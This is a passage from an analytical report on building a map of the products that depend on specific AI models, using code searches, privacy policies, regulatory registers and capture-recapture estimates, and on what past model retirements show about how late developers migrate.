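A search for the exact version finds only the first line. Adding the other public names to the search finds the next two. The fourth line doesn't indicate which model is used, but if the same program uses Anthropic's client library, it probably calls some version of Claude. A map could record this as a link to Anthropic with the model marked "Unknown".

Searching for a model's name alone produces many false matches. Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025), in *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, looked for open-source Android apps that use language models. Their first search, for 33 keywords such as "claude", "gpt" and "falcon", returned 89,170 code projects. Automatic filters cut these to 622, which the researchers checked by hand. Of the 518 in English, 132 used a language model, 340 did not, and the rest were unclear. Some false matches occurred because a keyword had another meaning, and others because a user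 had mentioned asking GPT for help with the code. Searching for a model's full identifier avoids most of these errors, but it still picks up price lists, tests and menus that offer dozens of models.

A second search, through the code of Android projects, added 17 apps, for a total of 149. Of these, 132 called a language model through its vendor's API. OpenAI's models appeared in 111 apps, Google's in 41 and Anthropic's in 5, with some apps using more than one vendor. These figures are too old to show current market shares. Most of the apps were also small, as at least half had a single contributor and the median app had eight stars.

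The main weakness of code searches is that they miss private code, such as a bank's or hospital's, and the projects they find are often hobbies and experiments. Public code is more useful for finding shared components. If a popular open-source framework uses Claude Opus 4.5 by default, many private products may have inherited that setting, and a warning to the framework's maintainers could also reach those products' developers.

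### Looking inside finished apps

Anyone can download an Android app and examine it, even if its source code is private. *LLMAID* (2025) describes a program that extracts an app's components and asks ChatGPT which of them provide AI features. In a test on ordinary apps, 97% of its identifications were correct, and it found 91% of the components present. It also found more than twice as many AI apps as an earlier method based on fixed rules. However, about 55% of the AI services were for computer vision. Knowing that an app contains AI narrows the search, but doesn't reveal which hosted model it calls, if any.

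Watching an app's network traffic can sometimes identify the model provider. In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching in July and August 2026. They could fully use only 20, because the other five required a code from an employer or healthcare provider. They decrypted the traffic of 8 of the 20 and could see only which servers the other 12 contacted.

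The researchers typed a distinctive phrase into the chatbots and looked for it in the traffic. In the five apps where they could enter the phrase and read the traffic, it went to the app maker's own servers. Those servers may then have sent it to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the researchers couldn't see that step from the phone. Apps are usually designed this way because an app that calls a provider directly has to contain the key to the developer's account, and anyone can extract that key.

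One app, the coaching app Rocky, did call a provider directly. It sent each message to Amazon's Polly service to turn it into speech, using a permanent Amazon key stored in the app. The traffic revealed this dependency only because of that security mistake. Rocky's privacy policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis.

### Sub-processor lists and privacy policies

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives outsiders another way to find a model's provider. A company that handles personal data for its customers needs their permission before passing the data to another company, known as a sub-processor. It usually gets general permission in advance and then has to tell customers about changes to its sub-processors. Many software companies do this by publishing a list of them.

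WebDialogAI, which makes website chatbots, publishes an unusually helpful list of its providers, *Sub-processors* (2026). It names Anthropic as the provider of the company's main model for writing chat responses and OpenAI as the provider for "background AI tasks", so Anthropic's retirement notices clearly matter to WebDialogAI. But the list doesn't give model versions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the January retirement affects it. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI's model could write the chat responses if Claude stopped working.

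These lists have some systematic gaps. A company doesn't have to list a model's provider if its product sends the model no personal data, for example if it only summarises public documents. A company that uses Claude through Bedrock may list only Amazon. Conversely, a provider may be listed because of one optional feature that few customers have turned on. The lists change, so it makes sense to save dated copies. No large study seems to have compared the lists with the models that products actually use.

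The GDPR gives more freedom to companies that collect data directly from consumers. They must disclose who receives the data, but can give categories of recipients instead of names. Of the 25 apps Georgiou and colleagues studied, 14 had policies stating that third-party AI services process users' data, and only 5 of these named the providers. The other 9 used phrases such as "AI services". Three more apps, Talkie, Ash and Neurofit, had an AI chatbot as their main feature but didn't mention third-party AI. They may run their own models or have left the provider out.

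Annual reports are another public source, but a weaker one. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to search 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. In 2025, about 45% of reports disclosed that the company was using AI. The suppliers they named were mostly a few large firms, led by Microsoft. A company that reports using Microsoft's AI tools could be relying on models from OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic, so the supplier's name rarely identifies the model. In passages that the researchers checked by hand, the search found 91% of the mentions of suppliers, but a third of the passages it flagged didn't contain one.

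### Registers in finance and government

Financial firms in the EU keep much more detailed records. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of all their technology service contracts and make it available to their supervisors. For services that support a critical or important function, the firm must also list the main subcontractors and their place in the chain.

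The register also has fields for how hard a service would be to replace, what would happen if it stopped, whether the firm has an exit plan and whether it has identified an alternative supplier. This is what someone planning a withdrawal most needs to know, and none of the other sources collects it systematically.

Suppose a bank uses Example Helpdesk's chatbot. The bank's register would list Example Helpdesk, and a supervisor could see how easily the bank thinks it could replace the chatbot. Anthropic would appear only if the chatbot supported a critical function and the bank judged Anthropic an important enough subcontractor. Claude Opus 4.5 would probably not appear, because the register describes contracts and types of service, such as software licences and cloud computing, and has no field for an AI model.

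DORA also shows that regulators can combine such records to find which firms rely on a given supplier. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors used the registers to help choose 19 technology suppliers for direct oversight because so many firms relied on them. The list included Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models many banks use through those three cloud companies. Adding a model identifier field to the registers would let supervisors find the financial firms that depend on a particular model, though the results would be only as accurate as the firms' entries.

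Governments publish inventories of their own AI systems. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in their 2024 inventory, which left out defence and intelligence. An entry gives the agency, the system's purpose and the project's stage, but often not the model used. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which government departments use to describe their tools, has separate fields for a model's name and version. A completed record could link a public service to an exact model if the department keeps it up to date.

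Agencies that buy AI depend on their suppliers for these details. In interviews reported in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), vendors who sell AI to governments said they couldn't disclose some information because companies such as OpenAI hadn't given it to them. Several suggested adding a standard menu of common foundation models to the disclosure form, since "everyone is using GPT". This menu would be very useful for a dependency map if it included versions. A vendor that calls GPT-4 itself knows the identifier it sends, even though it may not know how the model was trained.

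### Routing rankings and tool registries

For each model, OpenRouter, the reselling service that Bruckner used for his tests, ranks the public apps that send the most text through its service. Anyone planning for a model's withdrawal can therefore look up the model and find some of the products that depend on it. OpenRouter updates the rankings often enough to show whether an app is still using a model that is about to retire.

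OpenRouter can rank an app only if the developer adds the app's name or web address to the requests. Large companies often buy directly from the provider or through a cloud platform, so they may send OpenRouter nothing. The rankings also favour apps that process a lot of text, such as coding agents. Many of these let users pick the model, so they would keep working if they lost one. A product that sends the model only a few short requests a day, but can't work without it, may never appear in the rankings.

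The best-known registry of agent tools lists servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an AI model use outside tools such as calendars and databases. Each entry shows what a tool does and how to connect to it, but not which models or products use it, since any compatible model can. An entry can also list the settings a tool needs. If these include a key for Anthropic's API, the tool itself probably calls Claude.

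### Supply-chain graphs

Several research groups have built large graphs from public records like these. LLMSCBench, from *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025), is the best at linking applications to models. It starts from 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face and adds their models, datasets and software libraries. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) maps models and datasets on the same site. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies open-source packages for building and running language models.

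| Graph | Contents | Links applications to models? |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3,859 applications, 109,211 models, 2,474 datasets and 8,862 libraries | Yes, for 2,008 applications |
| Wang and colleagues | 12,180 code projects, 3,988 models and 708 datasets | Yes, for open-source code |
| Rahman and colleagues | 334,020 models and 68,634 datasets, with 462,524 links | No |
| Hu and colleagues | 13,486 software packages, with 28,704 links | No |

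Ma and colleagues found it fairly easy to list the libraries an application uses, because developers declare them in a standard file. Listing the models was harder, since the researchers relied on developers to state which ones they used, and they did so for only 52% of the applications. These statements are of little help in finding hosted models, because the field for them is meant for models on Hugging Face, and the developer of an application that calls Claude could leave it blank.

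The applications that declared their models used 2,975 different ones. Of these, 2,059 appeared in only one application, so withdrawing a model would usually affect just one declared application, but the image generator FLUX.1-dev appeared in 64. About 43% of the models were derived from others, so a search that stopped at the model an application named would often miss the foundation model underneath.

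Ma and colleagues also traced the relatives of these models and found that 161 models accounted for 90% of the 109,211 in the graph. This apparent concentration is partly a result of how they built the graph. They collected the descendants of models that applications already used, so a few large families were bound to dominate.

HuggingGraph has far more models but no products. On 30 June 2025, only 50,156 of the 1.8 million models on Hugging Face (2.79%) had a usable family tree, so the researchers also gathered links from the site's search pages and the text of model cards. Such a graph goes out of date quickly: they found 80,703 new models in the three weeks to 15 July. Their program updates the graph daily by comparing two lists of everything on the site.

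In the graph by Hu and colleagues, most groups of packages are tiny, but the five most used packages average 1,207 dependants each. One central package, the Hugging Face model-loading library transformers, has more than 1,300 direct and indirect dependants. Listing the dependants of Anthropic's client library in the same way would identify packages to inspect for calls to Claude, but it would miss finished products that aren't published as packages.

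None of these graphs links a commercial product to the exact version of the hosted model it uses, so they can't show which products a retirement notice affects.

### Tracing one product

The privacy policy of Rosebud, a journaling app that uses AI to respond to people's entries, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq, a company that runs other developers' open-weight models on its own chips. This is more than most of the apps in the study by Georgiou and colleagues disclosed, but the policy describes what Rosebud uses these companies for only as "advanced computational tasks", including AI.

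The app's traffic reveals a little more. Journal entries go to Rosebud's own servers, so Georgiou and colleagues couldn't see which provider received them next. But they found that the app also downloads a file listing the models Rosebud uses in production. The file included Google's Gemma, although the policy doesn't list Google as an AI provider.

The two records may be consistent. Gemma is open-weight, so Groq or Rosebud itself could run it without sending Google any data. In that case, if Google withdrew the model, the copy already in use wouldn't stop working.

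Someone preparing for the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 would still lack three facts about Rosebud. The first is whether it calls that version or another Claude model. Rosebud's file of production models might show which model it calls, provided the file matches what the servers do. Anyone monitoring the app could save a copy whenever the file changed.

Claude's role in the app is also unclear. It might write the replies to journal entries, or it might only check them for signs of a crisis, in which case losing it could be more dangerous but less visible. Finally, Rosebud's three providers might serve as fallbacks for one another, or each might do a different job, so that losing any one would break part of the app.

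The other sources are unlikely to help. Rosebud is a commercial app, so its server code is probably private, and a journaling company has no DORA register. Fingerprinting the app's answers might suggest a model family, but it is too unreliable to identify the version. If Rosebud calls Anthropic's own API, Anthropic can see the exact model identifier, but not what the calls are for or how many people keep a journal with the app. Rosebud could find all three from its own code and settings.

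## Joining the records and estimating what is missing

Rosebud's privacy policy and its file of production models listed different suppliers, and both lists may be right. A map of thousands of products will contain many such cases. Whoever builds it needs a format that can hold conflicting evidence, rules for deciding when two names refer to the same model, and an estimate of how many products appear in no record.

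### One format for every record

On the map, each exact version of a model needs its own node, and each piece of evidence that links two nodes gets its own entry. For the support chatbot of Example Helpdesk, the invented firm whose bill of materials appeared earlier, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Claude Opus 4.5 (20251101) | Identifies the version that a withdrawal affects |
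| Dependant | Support Chatbot 4.2 | The next release may use another model |
| Kind of link | Calls a hosted model | Determines what fails |
| Route | Anthropic's own API | Each platform has its own retirement date |
| Name as written | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | Allows someone to redo a faulty match |
| Source | Example Helpdesk's AIBOM | Allows someone to check the entry |
| Date of evidence | 1 December 2026 | Helps to settle conflicts |
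| Confidence | High | Decides whom to contact first |

"High" confidence could mean that the product's maker or the model's provider gave the exact model identifier, "medium" that an outsider found it in public code, and "low" that someone inferred it from a supplier's name or the product's answers. Percentages are worth using only after someone has checked a sample of entries. If 40 of 50 checked medium entries are correct, "medium" means about 80%.

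The steps for building the map are:

1. Save a dated copy of every source record.
2. Turn each statement into an entry that runs from supplier to dependant, reversing it if the record lists a product's ingredients.
3. Match each name to a node, or create a placeholder if there is no match.
4. Group the entries that support the same link, but keep them all.
5. Search downstream from the model, and list the well-supported dependants separately from the possible ones.

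Keeping every entry matters when records disagree. If Example Helpdesk's sub-processor list names Anthropic without a version, that listing becomes a second entry with the model marked "Unknown" and doesn't overwrite the exact identifier in the bill. The second entry adds little confidence because the same employee may have written both documents.

### Matching the names

A single model can have many names. The formats in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* give Claude Opus 4.5 these identifiers:

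| Where the product gets the model | Identifier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 |
| Anthropic's API, using an alias | claude-opus-4-5 |
| Amazon Bedrock | anthropic.claude-opus-4-5-20251101-v1:0 |
| Amazon Bedrock, routed across regions | global.anthropic.claude-opus-4-5-20251101-v1:0 |
| Google Cloud | claude-opus-4-5@20251101 |

Amazon uses two naming schemes for Claude models. Bedrock adds prefixes to the identifiers, but Claude Platform on AWS uses Anthropic's own identifiers without them, according to AWS's *Available models*. An identifier without a prefix therefore doesn't prove that a product buys from Anthropic directly.

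Anthropic says versions with the same date are identical on every platform, so all these names can map to one model node. The platform belongs in the "route" field.

An alias is harder to match because the version it points to can change. The alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the newest dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic released a newer version, every program using the alias would switch to it without a code change. The map should store the alias as written, along with the version it pointed to on the date of the evidence.

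Claude identifiers without a date are aliases only for models before the 4.6 generation. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 can move to a newer version. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left the date out of its identifiers, and each one, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to a single fixed version.

A table of known identifiers is better for matching model names than a program that looks for similar spellings. The names claude-opus-4-5 and claude-opus-4-6 differ by one character but refer to models with different retirement dates. A person should check any name that isn't in the table.

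Companies and products need similar rules. A map could easily list Cursor and its maker, Anysphere, as two unrelated companies. Company registration numbers are the safest way to match organisations, but most public records leave them out. Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater had this problem in *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) when they compared Polish firms in a government database with those on a job site. The job site gave no tax numbers, so they matched company names and used automated Google searches to identify the rest. They checked 50 matched firms by hand for each quarter of 2018 and found no errors. Finding no errors in 200 matches means the true error rate was probably below about 1.5%, so a check of this size is worth the effort.

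### Estimating the total from two lists

Once the names match, the overlap between two lists can indicate how many products are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many animals in a second catch are marked. Software researchers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects reviewers have missed.

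Suppose that a search of public code finds 400 products that use a model, a set of sub-processor lists yields 250, and 100 products are on both. The code search found 100 of the 250 products on the other list, or 40%. If the two lists are independent, it should also have found about 40% of all the products that use the model. The estimated total is therefore 400 / 0.4, or 1,000. The general formula is:

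estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both

The combined lists hold 400 + 250 − 100 = 550 different products, so their coverage (the share of real dependants they contain) is about 55%. Allowing only for chance error, the true total could be roughly 870 to 1,120.

The estimate becomes unstable when the overlap is small. If the same two lists shared only two products, it would be 50,000, and one more shared product would cut it to about 33,000. A common variant, the Chapman estimate, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 996 in the original example and about 33,500 for an overlap of two.

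*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the method's four assumptions: the population doesn't change between the lists, every member is equally likely to appear on a given list, the lists are independent, and no member is misidentified. Records of AI products are likely to violate all four.

**Well-known products.** A popular product is more likely to have public code, a detailed privacy policy and press coverage, so it tends to appear on both lists. In this invented example, the real total is 1,000 and the lists are the same size as before:

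| | Well-known products | Other products | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| On list B | 130 | 120 | 250 |
| On both | 104 | 36 | 140 |
| On at least one | 186 | 324 | 510 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 800 | 714 |

Applying the formula to all the products together gives 714, which is 286 too low, so coverage appears to be 71% (510 / 714) when it is really 51%. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer because the lists are independent within each group. In practice, an analyst could group products by number of users or company size, but this corrects only for the differences that the grouping captures.

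Errors in identifying products usually make the estimate too high. If 50 of the 250 products on list B don't use the model, they lengthen that list but are unlikely to appear on list A. Removing them would lower the estimate from 1,000 to 400 × 200 / 100 = 800. Failing to recognise the same product under two names also raises the estimate, because it shrinks the overlap between the lists.

In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of false matches using software whose true dependencies they knew. They used the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026, which is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The compiled files record exactly which parts of the proof use which others. They treated this record as one list and the results of a text search as the other.

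In a random sample of 1,000 files, a simple text search proposed 14,704 links to other files, of which 82% were real. The resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number of links. A more careful search, in which 87% of the proposed links were real, gave an estimate 1.14 times the true number. The simple search found only 16% of the true links, but this didn't affect the estimate, because when one list is complete and correct, the error depends only on the share of links in the other list that are real (1 / 0.818 = 1.22). Takamatsu and colleagues didn't test two incomplete lists, which is what anyone mapping AI products has.

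The simple search also found 97% of the links within a file but 16% of those between files, so the researchers recommend a separate estimate for each type of link. A map of a model's dependants would need one estimate for products that call the model and another for derived models, because the two types of link come from very different records.

**Lists that exclude each other.** Beręsewicz and colleagues applied the method to real company records to estimate how many Polish firms had a job vacancy. At the end of the first quarter of 2018, public employment offices listed 12,118 firms with recent vacancies and the job site Pracuj.pl listed 8,055. Only 634 firms were on both lists, so the formula gave a total of 153,960, compared with the official survey's estimate of 54,655.

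The researchers think the overlap was much smaller than chance would produce because firms using the public offices tended to avoid Pracuj.pl, which charges for advertisements and attracts a different kind of applicant. They built a model that allows for this and got an estimate of 73,536.

The two lists together held 19,539 firms, so they covered 13%, 27% or 36% of the total, depending on which of the three totals is closest to the truth. The survey is an imperfect standard because about 37% of the firms it contacted didn't respond and it counted some branches separately. The adjusted figure depends on the assumption that large and small firms were equally likely to use the public offices, which is doubtful because large firms were over-represented there.

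Separating large firms from the rest made the unadjusted estimate worse, raising it to about 362,000, although the same step had worked well in the invented example. Large firms often appeared on both lists, and before they were separated, this overlap had offset part of the error.

Lists of Claude customers could have the same problem. A developer who buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock has little reason to have an account with Anthropic as well, so Amazon's and Anthropic's lists would barely overlap, and the formula would give a huge estimate of the number of missing products. It is better to combine the two lists, then compare the result with a list from a different kind of source, such as a survey of software firms.

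The lists also have to cover the same period. Beręsewicz and colleagues dropped advertisements more than 30 days old, because the public offices kept some for over a year while Pracuj.pl archived its own after a month. For a foundation model, a researcher could limit the comparison to records from the same quarter.

### Products that no list contains

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of products only if they had some chance of appearing on each list. Takamatsu and colleagues show how missing a whole category can lead to mistakes. Volunteers tidying up the Riemann proof had been deleting parts that no other file used. There were 454,574 such parts, but 96.5% of them were in use within their own file. One volunteer, a member of the research team, also searched within the files but missed names written in a certain way. He deleted eight parts, six of which were in use, and restored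 those six three minutes later.

Correcting for missing links can make an estimate less accurate. In earlier work on citations between mathematics textbooks, the group counted items that no other item cited. Removing a tenth of the links at random raised the count from the true 821 to 889, and a correction formula brought it back to 821. When the group instead removed links of one type, the count was 878, and the formula lowered it to 494.

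The fewer dependants a model has, the more likely an incomplete map is to show none. If a map holds a random 55% of all links, a model with one dependant has a 45% chance of showing none, compared with 9% for a model with three. "No known dependants" is therefore a reason to look further before withdrawing a model.

The Hugging Face Hub could close some of the gaps by requiring uploaders to name a parent model or declare that there is none. This would reduce undeclared parents more than fuller model cards would. Many bills of materials and supplier inventories already exist, but the companies that wrote them keep them internal. These companies could give a regulator or trusted intermediary the few fields that a withdrawal map needs.

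Other dependants would stay hidden even if every company kept good records:

| Gap | Why it remains | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Private downloads | People can copy weights and pass them on without using the Hub again | Public notices where users of the model are likely to look |
| Isolated networks | The system sends no outside traffic, and its owner may keep its contents secret | Questions from a regulator or security agency |
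| Models trained on another model's outputs | The trained model runs without its source, and its developer may have broken the source's terms of use | Questions to the developer, who may not answer truthfully |
| Informal use by staff | The employer doesn't know about it | Anonymous surveys and checks of network traffic |

Informal use is common, but survey estimates of how common vary. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries and estimated that between a fifth and a third of workers use AI outside the control of their IT department, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. The respondents all worked for organisations with at least 1,000 people, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, so the survey doesn't cover small firms.

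Other figures are higher. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using tools their employer has banned. Every banned tool is also unapproved, so the higher figure for banned tools probably reflects different samples or questions. The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. It found that 58% intentionally used AI at work and that almost half admitted to doing so inappropriately, which could include misusing an approved tool.

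Contracts would leave out much of the AI use at work. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, but employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The study was fairly small, with interviews at 52 organisations and responses from 153 senior leaders.

These percentages can't be turned into links on a map because they count workers or companies rather than models, and someone who uses a chatbot may not know which version they are using. They are more useful as a warning that an employer's inventory may be incomplete if it shows no use of AI.

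### What happened with software inventories

Bills of materials for ordinary software show how incomplete an inventory can be. In tests by Prado and colleagues, cdxgen listed at least 98.7% of the packages in JavaScript projects, but Syft listed only 44% and Trivy 33%. On Rust projects, cdxgen was again almost complete, Syft listed 100%, and Trivy listed 84%. Some of the gap comes from deliberate choices about which packages to count.

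If a project had no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty bill of materials. Anyone who added that bill to a map without checking would record the project as having no dependencies. Entering "Unknown" whenever a bill is empty would be safer.

The details recorded for each component are often less reliable than the list of components. Every tool tested in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* was less than 20% accurate for suppliers and licences. According to *Beyond Compliance*, when versions are missing, security software has to either flag too many components or ignore some that are affected. Anyone mapping AI models faces the same choice when a record names only "Claude". Combining bills of materials can help because no single tool fills in every field, and *sbom-unifier* (2026) presents a framework for doing this.

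The best-known test of software inventories began on 9 December 2021, when a flaw in Log4j became public. Log4j is a free component that records what a program does, and thousands of other software packages included it. Attackers could use the flaw to take control of a computer, so organisations had to find their copies of Log4j quickly.

The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, found that there was no "customer list" for Log4j and that its volunteer developers didn't know who used it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had people ready to act.

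Bills of materials were little help in finding Log4j. The panel spoke to groups representing organisations that used them, and none reported using one for this purpose. It blamed inconsistent fields, missing version numbers and a lack of software that could read the bills automatically. It also accepted that cataloguing components in enough detail could take too much work to be practical.

Searching public dependency records was much faster. Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the main collection of Java packages, and by 16 December had counted 35,863 packages that depended on the affected Log4j code. Only about 7,000 did so directly. In more than 80% of cases, Log4j was more than one level down the dependency chain, and most often it was at least five levels down. A company that checked only the components it had chosen would usually have missed it.

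The first count of packages affected by the Log4j vulnerability was more than twice as high as it should have been, because the official notice listed both log4j-core and log4j-api. A later correction listed only log4j-core, which reduced the count to just over 17,000. A notice that named a family of models when only one version was faulty could cause the same kind of overcount. The Log4j search also missed programs that companies gave directly to their customers, because it covered only packages in Maven Central.

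CISA started a public list four days after the news broke to find affected commercial products. Researchers and software makers added products to it, and people responding to the flaw found it useful. An AI developer or government could open a similar list at the start of a sudden model withdrawal, since product makers can report their own dependence faster than an outsider can discover it.

The provider of a hosted model is much better placed than Log4j's developers were to find dependants, because it has a list of accounts. Missed dependants are also found sooner, because a program that calls a retired model gets an error. A program with an old copy of Log4j keeps working, so the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more. Open-weight models are closer to Log4j, since a forgotten copy of a faulty model can keep running for years without anyone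 noticing.

### How fast a map ages, and how to test it

Some links, such as the one between a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B and its base model, never go out of date. But a product can switch to a different hosted model in minutes, and the January retirement will make every link to Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's API obsolete, 14 months after the model came out. New products also appear, so a map can include products that no longer depend on a model while missing new ones that do.

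The Log4j response shows how unevenly developers update software. Within a week, they had released fixed versions of 4,620 of the packages on Google's original list, or 13%. But for earlier critical flaws in Java packages, fewer than half of the affected packages had ever been fixed. A map of a model's users would probably also go out of date fastest just after a retirement notice, when attentive developers switch to another model. The products still using the old model would then probably include a group that nobody maintains.

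There seems to be no published figure for how often AI products change models, but a map's maintainers can measure it. If they recheck 100 links from three months ago and find that 12 products have switched, about 4% of links go out of date each month, and at that rate roughly 60% would still be correct after a year. They could then set an expiry date for each kind of link and recheck those that pass it, starting with the most important products.

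Testing for missing products requires a list of known users that wasn't used to build the map. For a hosted model, the provider could draw 100 accounts at random from its logs and ask their owners which products use the model. If 55 of 100 such products are on the map, the map covers about 55% of direct customers' products, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way. This test doesn't assume that two imperfect lists are independent, but it leaves out customers of cloud platforms and everyone further downstream.

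An outsider without access to the logs could survey software firms instead. This takes far more work, because most firms won't use the model. If 2% do, finding 100 users requires answers from about 5,000 firms.

Testing a map only on companies whose use of a model is already public knowledge overstates its coverage. In the invented example, the two lists held 186 of the 200 well-known products and 324 of the 800 others. A test using only the well-known products would put coverage at 93%, but coverage of all 1,000 products was 51%.

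The map's maintainers should separately check for false links by drawing entries from the map at random and asking the products' makers to confirm them. They should also add any missing products that the tests turn up. Once they do, the same sample can't be used to measure coverage, so the next test needs a new one.

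## Estimating the work of withdrawal from the map

To estimate the work a model's withdrawal would cause, the map has to record what makes migration, the change to another model, slow or expensive. A list of 500 dependants alone doesn't show whether their developers would need an afternoon or half a year to migrate. The best evidence on what makes migration slow or expensive comes from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a September study of how open-source projects responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models.

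### How Kim found the migrations

A commit on GitHub is a record of a saved change to a project, with the changed lines, the date and a short message. Kim searched the messages of commits made between 2024 and September 2026, using 22 queries that combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". The search returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects.

A program then matched these commits to a table of 46 retirements, which Kim compiled from the three companies' pages. It kept a commit only if the message named a model in the table and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". It dropped commits by automated update tools and those made more than 30 days before the retirement was public. It also dropped commits that moved a project to the retiring model instead of away from it, for example from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash. This last check removed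 a third of the candidates. Of the 5,139 commits left, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

Matching words in commit messages is crude, so two graduate researchers from Kim's group independently reviewed the same sample of 300 matched commits. Both agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. The others included routine updates to lists of models, moves in the wrong direction and commits that only mentioned a model's name.

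False matches were more common among early commits, those made before a shutdown. Depending on the provider, 24% to 80% of early commits were genuine, compared with 48% to 86% of late ones. Kim corrected for this by weighting each group by its share of genuine commits. Suppose a search finds 300 early commits and 700 late ones, so that 70% are late. If 40% of the early commits and 70% of the late ones are genuine, the search has found 120 early migrations and 490 late ones, and the corrected late share is 80%.

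### Most developers migrate late

In Kim's data, reweighting raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late migrations, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

The two researchers judged that 40% of the genuine late migrations repaired a product in use. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied up a list of models. Multiplying the 40% by the 82% of genuine migrations that were late suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations repaired a live product after the model had gone. This figure is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of commits for each provider, but it is a better starting point than 82% for predicting emergencies.

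Some failures went unnoticed. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the program caught the error from the retired model and carried on, such as by showing an apology or returning an empty result. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Makers of such products may not learn of a withdrawal from the failure itself, so they need a direct warning more than most.

Several properties that might seem to indicate a well-prepared project didn't predict when it would migrate:

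- **Popularity.** After Kim removed projects that mainly maintain lists of models, the late share was between 80% and 82% in every group, from projects with no stars to those with at least 100.
- **Experience.** Among 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements, 73% were late the first time and 73% at later ones. They did get faster, with a median delay of 22 days instead of 45.
- **An abstraction layer.** This is software between a product and its models that lets a developer change the model in one place. Before reweighting, 70% of the projects that already had one migrated late, compared with 72% of those without.

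These figures leave out both ends of the range. Kim's data contain only projects that eventually migrated, so they exclude unmaintained projects that never make the commit. They also exclude developers who keep the model's name in a private setting and can migrate on time without leaving a public trace. The data come entirely from public code, and a bank with engineers on call might respond much faster than a typical open-source project, or much slower if every change needs approval.

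### How much notice helps

The share of migrations that came late varied with how much notice the provider gave. After reweighting, it was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, 13% of migrations came late.

Kim fitted a logistic regression to the OpenAI and Anthropic commits. It estimates how the odds of a late migration (the chance that it is late divided by the chance that it isn't) change with the length of notice. The reweighted coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice is −1.36. Multiplying the notice by some number therefore multiplies the odds by that number to the power of −1.36. For an increase from 60 to 180 days, starting from Anthropic's 89%, the calculation is:

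```
odds with 60 days' notice    = 0.89 / 0.11          = 8.1
effect of tripling notice    = (180 / 60) ^ -1.36   = 0.22
odds with 180 days' notice   = 8.1 x 0.22           = 1.8
late share                   = 1.8 / (1 + 1.8)      = 64%
```

On this estimate, tripling the notice would bring the late share down from 89% to about 64%. The individual retirements suggest that this is optimistic. These are Kim's figures before reweighting:

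| Retired model or interface | Days of notice | Late share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Much of the apparent effect comes from the Assistants API. The late share for the other five OpenAI retirements that Kim lists, which had 179 to 234 days' notice, is about 78%, compared with 86% for Anthropic, so about four extra months' notice seems to have helped only a little. The Assistants API is unusual because leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a name, which may have made developers plan ahead. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

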